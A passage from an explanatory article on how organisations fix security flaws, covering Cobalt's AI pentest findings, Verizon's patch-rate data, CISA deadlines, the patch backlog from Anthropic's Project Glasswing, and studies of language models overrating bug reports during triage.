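They would also need every company to judge attacks in the same way. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) shows that the choice of evaluator alone can change the attack success rate, so two companies with identical chatbots could send in quite different data.

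### How much do companies fix?

Cobalt, which businesses hire to attack their systems and report weaknesses, has the best-known figures for AI products. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that Cobalt's testers rated 32% of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations. That was up from 21% a year earlier but was the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds.

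These figures describe Cobalt's clients, who paid for a test and chose which products to submit. If they mostly submit the AI products that worry them, the 32% is too high for AI products in general. But companies that never test could easily be worse.

The 38% also has several possible explanations. Some clients may have ignored the report. Others may be waiting for a model developer, or may have blocked the attack with a mitigation that doesn't count as a resolution. The rise from 21% could mean that companies have got better at fixing AI flaws, or that this year's clients had easier ones. The figure can't show whether clients fixed the most dangerous findings first.

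Managers seem more optimistic than the people doing the work. In the same report, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently meets its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Organisations with an ongoing testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test only occasionally or for compliance. They probably also have more money and staff, which may explain part of the difference.

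For ordinary software, the largest recent dataset shows organisations fixing a smaller share of the flaws that attackers are known to use, and taking longer to do it. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's annual breach report found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The true delay is longer, because the median can't include the roughly three-quarters of flaws that weren't fully fixed.

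The data come partly from Qualys, which supplied over a billion records of fixes across four years of reports, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Qualys sells tools for managing such fixes, so its customers are presumably better equipped than most. The growth in AI-assisted bug hunting can't explain the decline, because Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate it. The decline is partly due to organisations having more KEV flaws to patch.

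Cobalt's 38% and Verizon's 26% aren't directly comparable. A KEV flaw usually has a patch, but an organisation may have to install it on thousands of machines before the flaw counts as fully fixed. An AI finding may affect only one product but have no patch.

### Can agencies meet CISA's deadlines?

CISA handles overload by letting most flaws wait. At the large agency where it put 1% of flaws in the three-day tier, another 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reports. That leaves 39% with deadlines of 14 or 60 days.

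Tenable explains that the analysis counts each flaw on each machine separately. One urgent flaw on 5,000 laptops therefore counts 5,000 times, though a single automatic update might fix them all. A few entries in the three-day tier could each take a week of work if they involve old servers that are risky to restart. The 1% figure measures the share of repairs that are urgent, and is a poor guide to how many engineers an agency needs. The percentages also come from only one of the agencies with which CISA discussed the deadlines beforehand.

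Verizon's figures give good reason to doubt that everyone will comply. CISA allows at most 14 days to fix a KEV flaw, and the median full fix in Verizon's sample takes three times as long. Federal agencies may do better than that, because they were already under orders to fix these flaws and the sample also includes other organizations. Nobody can measure compliance until the full set of deadlines takes effect.

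### The backlog from Project Glasswing

Meanwhile, AI is adding to the number of flaws in ordinary software that the same engineers have to patch. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The company also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects:

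| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so the reported flaws are not simply a subset of those that outside firms checked. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity.

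People limit the pace of every stage after discovery. VulnCheck calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its list of some 23,000 candidate flaws at its pace until then. Anthropic has since reported about 3,500 more findings, but the list has grown by nearly 15,000.

The patched total should rise, since many reports are recent and patches take time to write and test. It had already tripled from the 202 fixes VulnCheck counted about five months into the project. Some candidates will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates. According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings in November after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

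In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about an earlier status report, saying that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. The company now publishes a ledger that lets outsiders check later disclosures against what it recorded at the time, but the ledger still doesn't show how much of the maintainers' time the reports take. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) proposes that companies publish the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' work. That would be a better measure than the number of flaws found, because many minor but genuine bugs can delay the repair of a serious one.

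Large vendors are coping better than volunteers. In an update on the project, Anthropic said that a release from Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing. But every patch a vendor releases makes more work for its customers. If a company's two engineers spend the week installing five times as many updates, they have to put off fixing a missing permission check in the company's chatbot, even if the team ranked that flaw correctly.

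### What can AI do for triage?

AI can help with this work, but models have done poorly in tests where they judge a flaw from a written description. *Narratives Mislead*, which found that language models overrated bug bounty reports, tested eight models on 240 reports whose scores the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. Up to 42% of the ratings were wrong by two or more severity levels. With worked examples in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

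Errors in one direction damage a queue more than random ones. If a model rates nearly every flaw as high, the team can't use the ratings to tell the few serious flaws from the minor ones. Subtracting a point from every score doesn't correct this, because the model overrates some reports more than others.

Models seem to make the same mistake elsewhere. *FORGE* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language models answering SSVC's questions overestimated the danger and agreed poorly with experts. VulnCheck also judged that Claude's severity ratings for its own Glasswing findings were too high, but couldn't tell why because Anthropic hadn't published the criteria.

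The share of reported flaws that prove real varies widely. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the bug bounty for curl, a widely used data-transfer program, closed permanently after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. By contrast, outside firms confirmed 94% of the Claude findings they reviewed for Anthropic. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may never fix, and it covers only the findings the firms have reviewed so far. Still, different definitions of a confirmed flaw can't explain so wide a gap, which shows how much the result depends on the model and on the checking done before anyone sends a report.

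Adding more AI reviewers doesn't reliably catch false findings. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to find objections, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. An AI triager should therefore try the attack, as a human tester would, instead of giving an opinion on the researcher's write-up.

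No published trial seems to have measured AI-assisted triage in a working security team, so nobody can say whether it gets serious flaws fixed sooner. A company can run a small trial itself by giving the model last year's reports with the outcomes removed, then counting how many minor flaws it ranks above the ones that turned out to matter.
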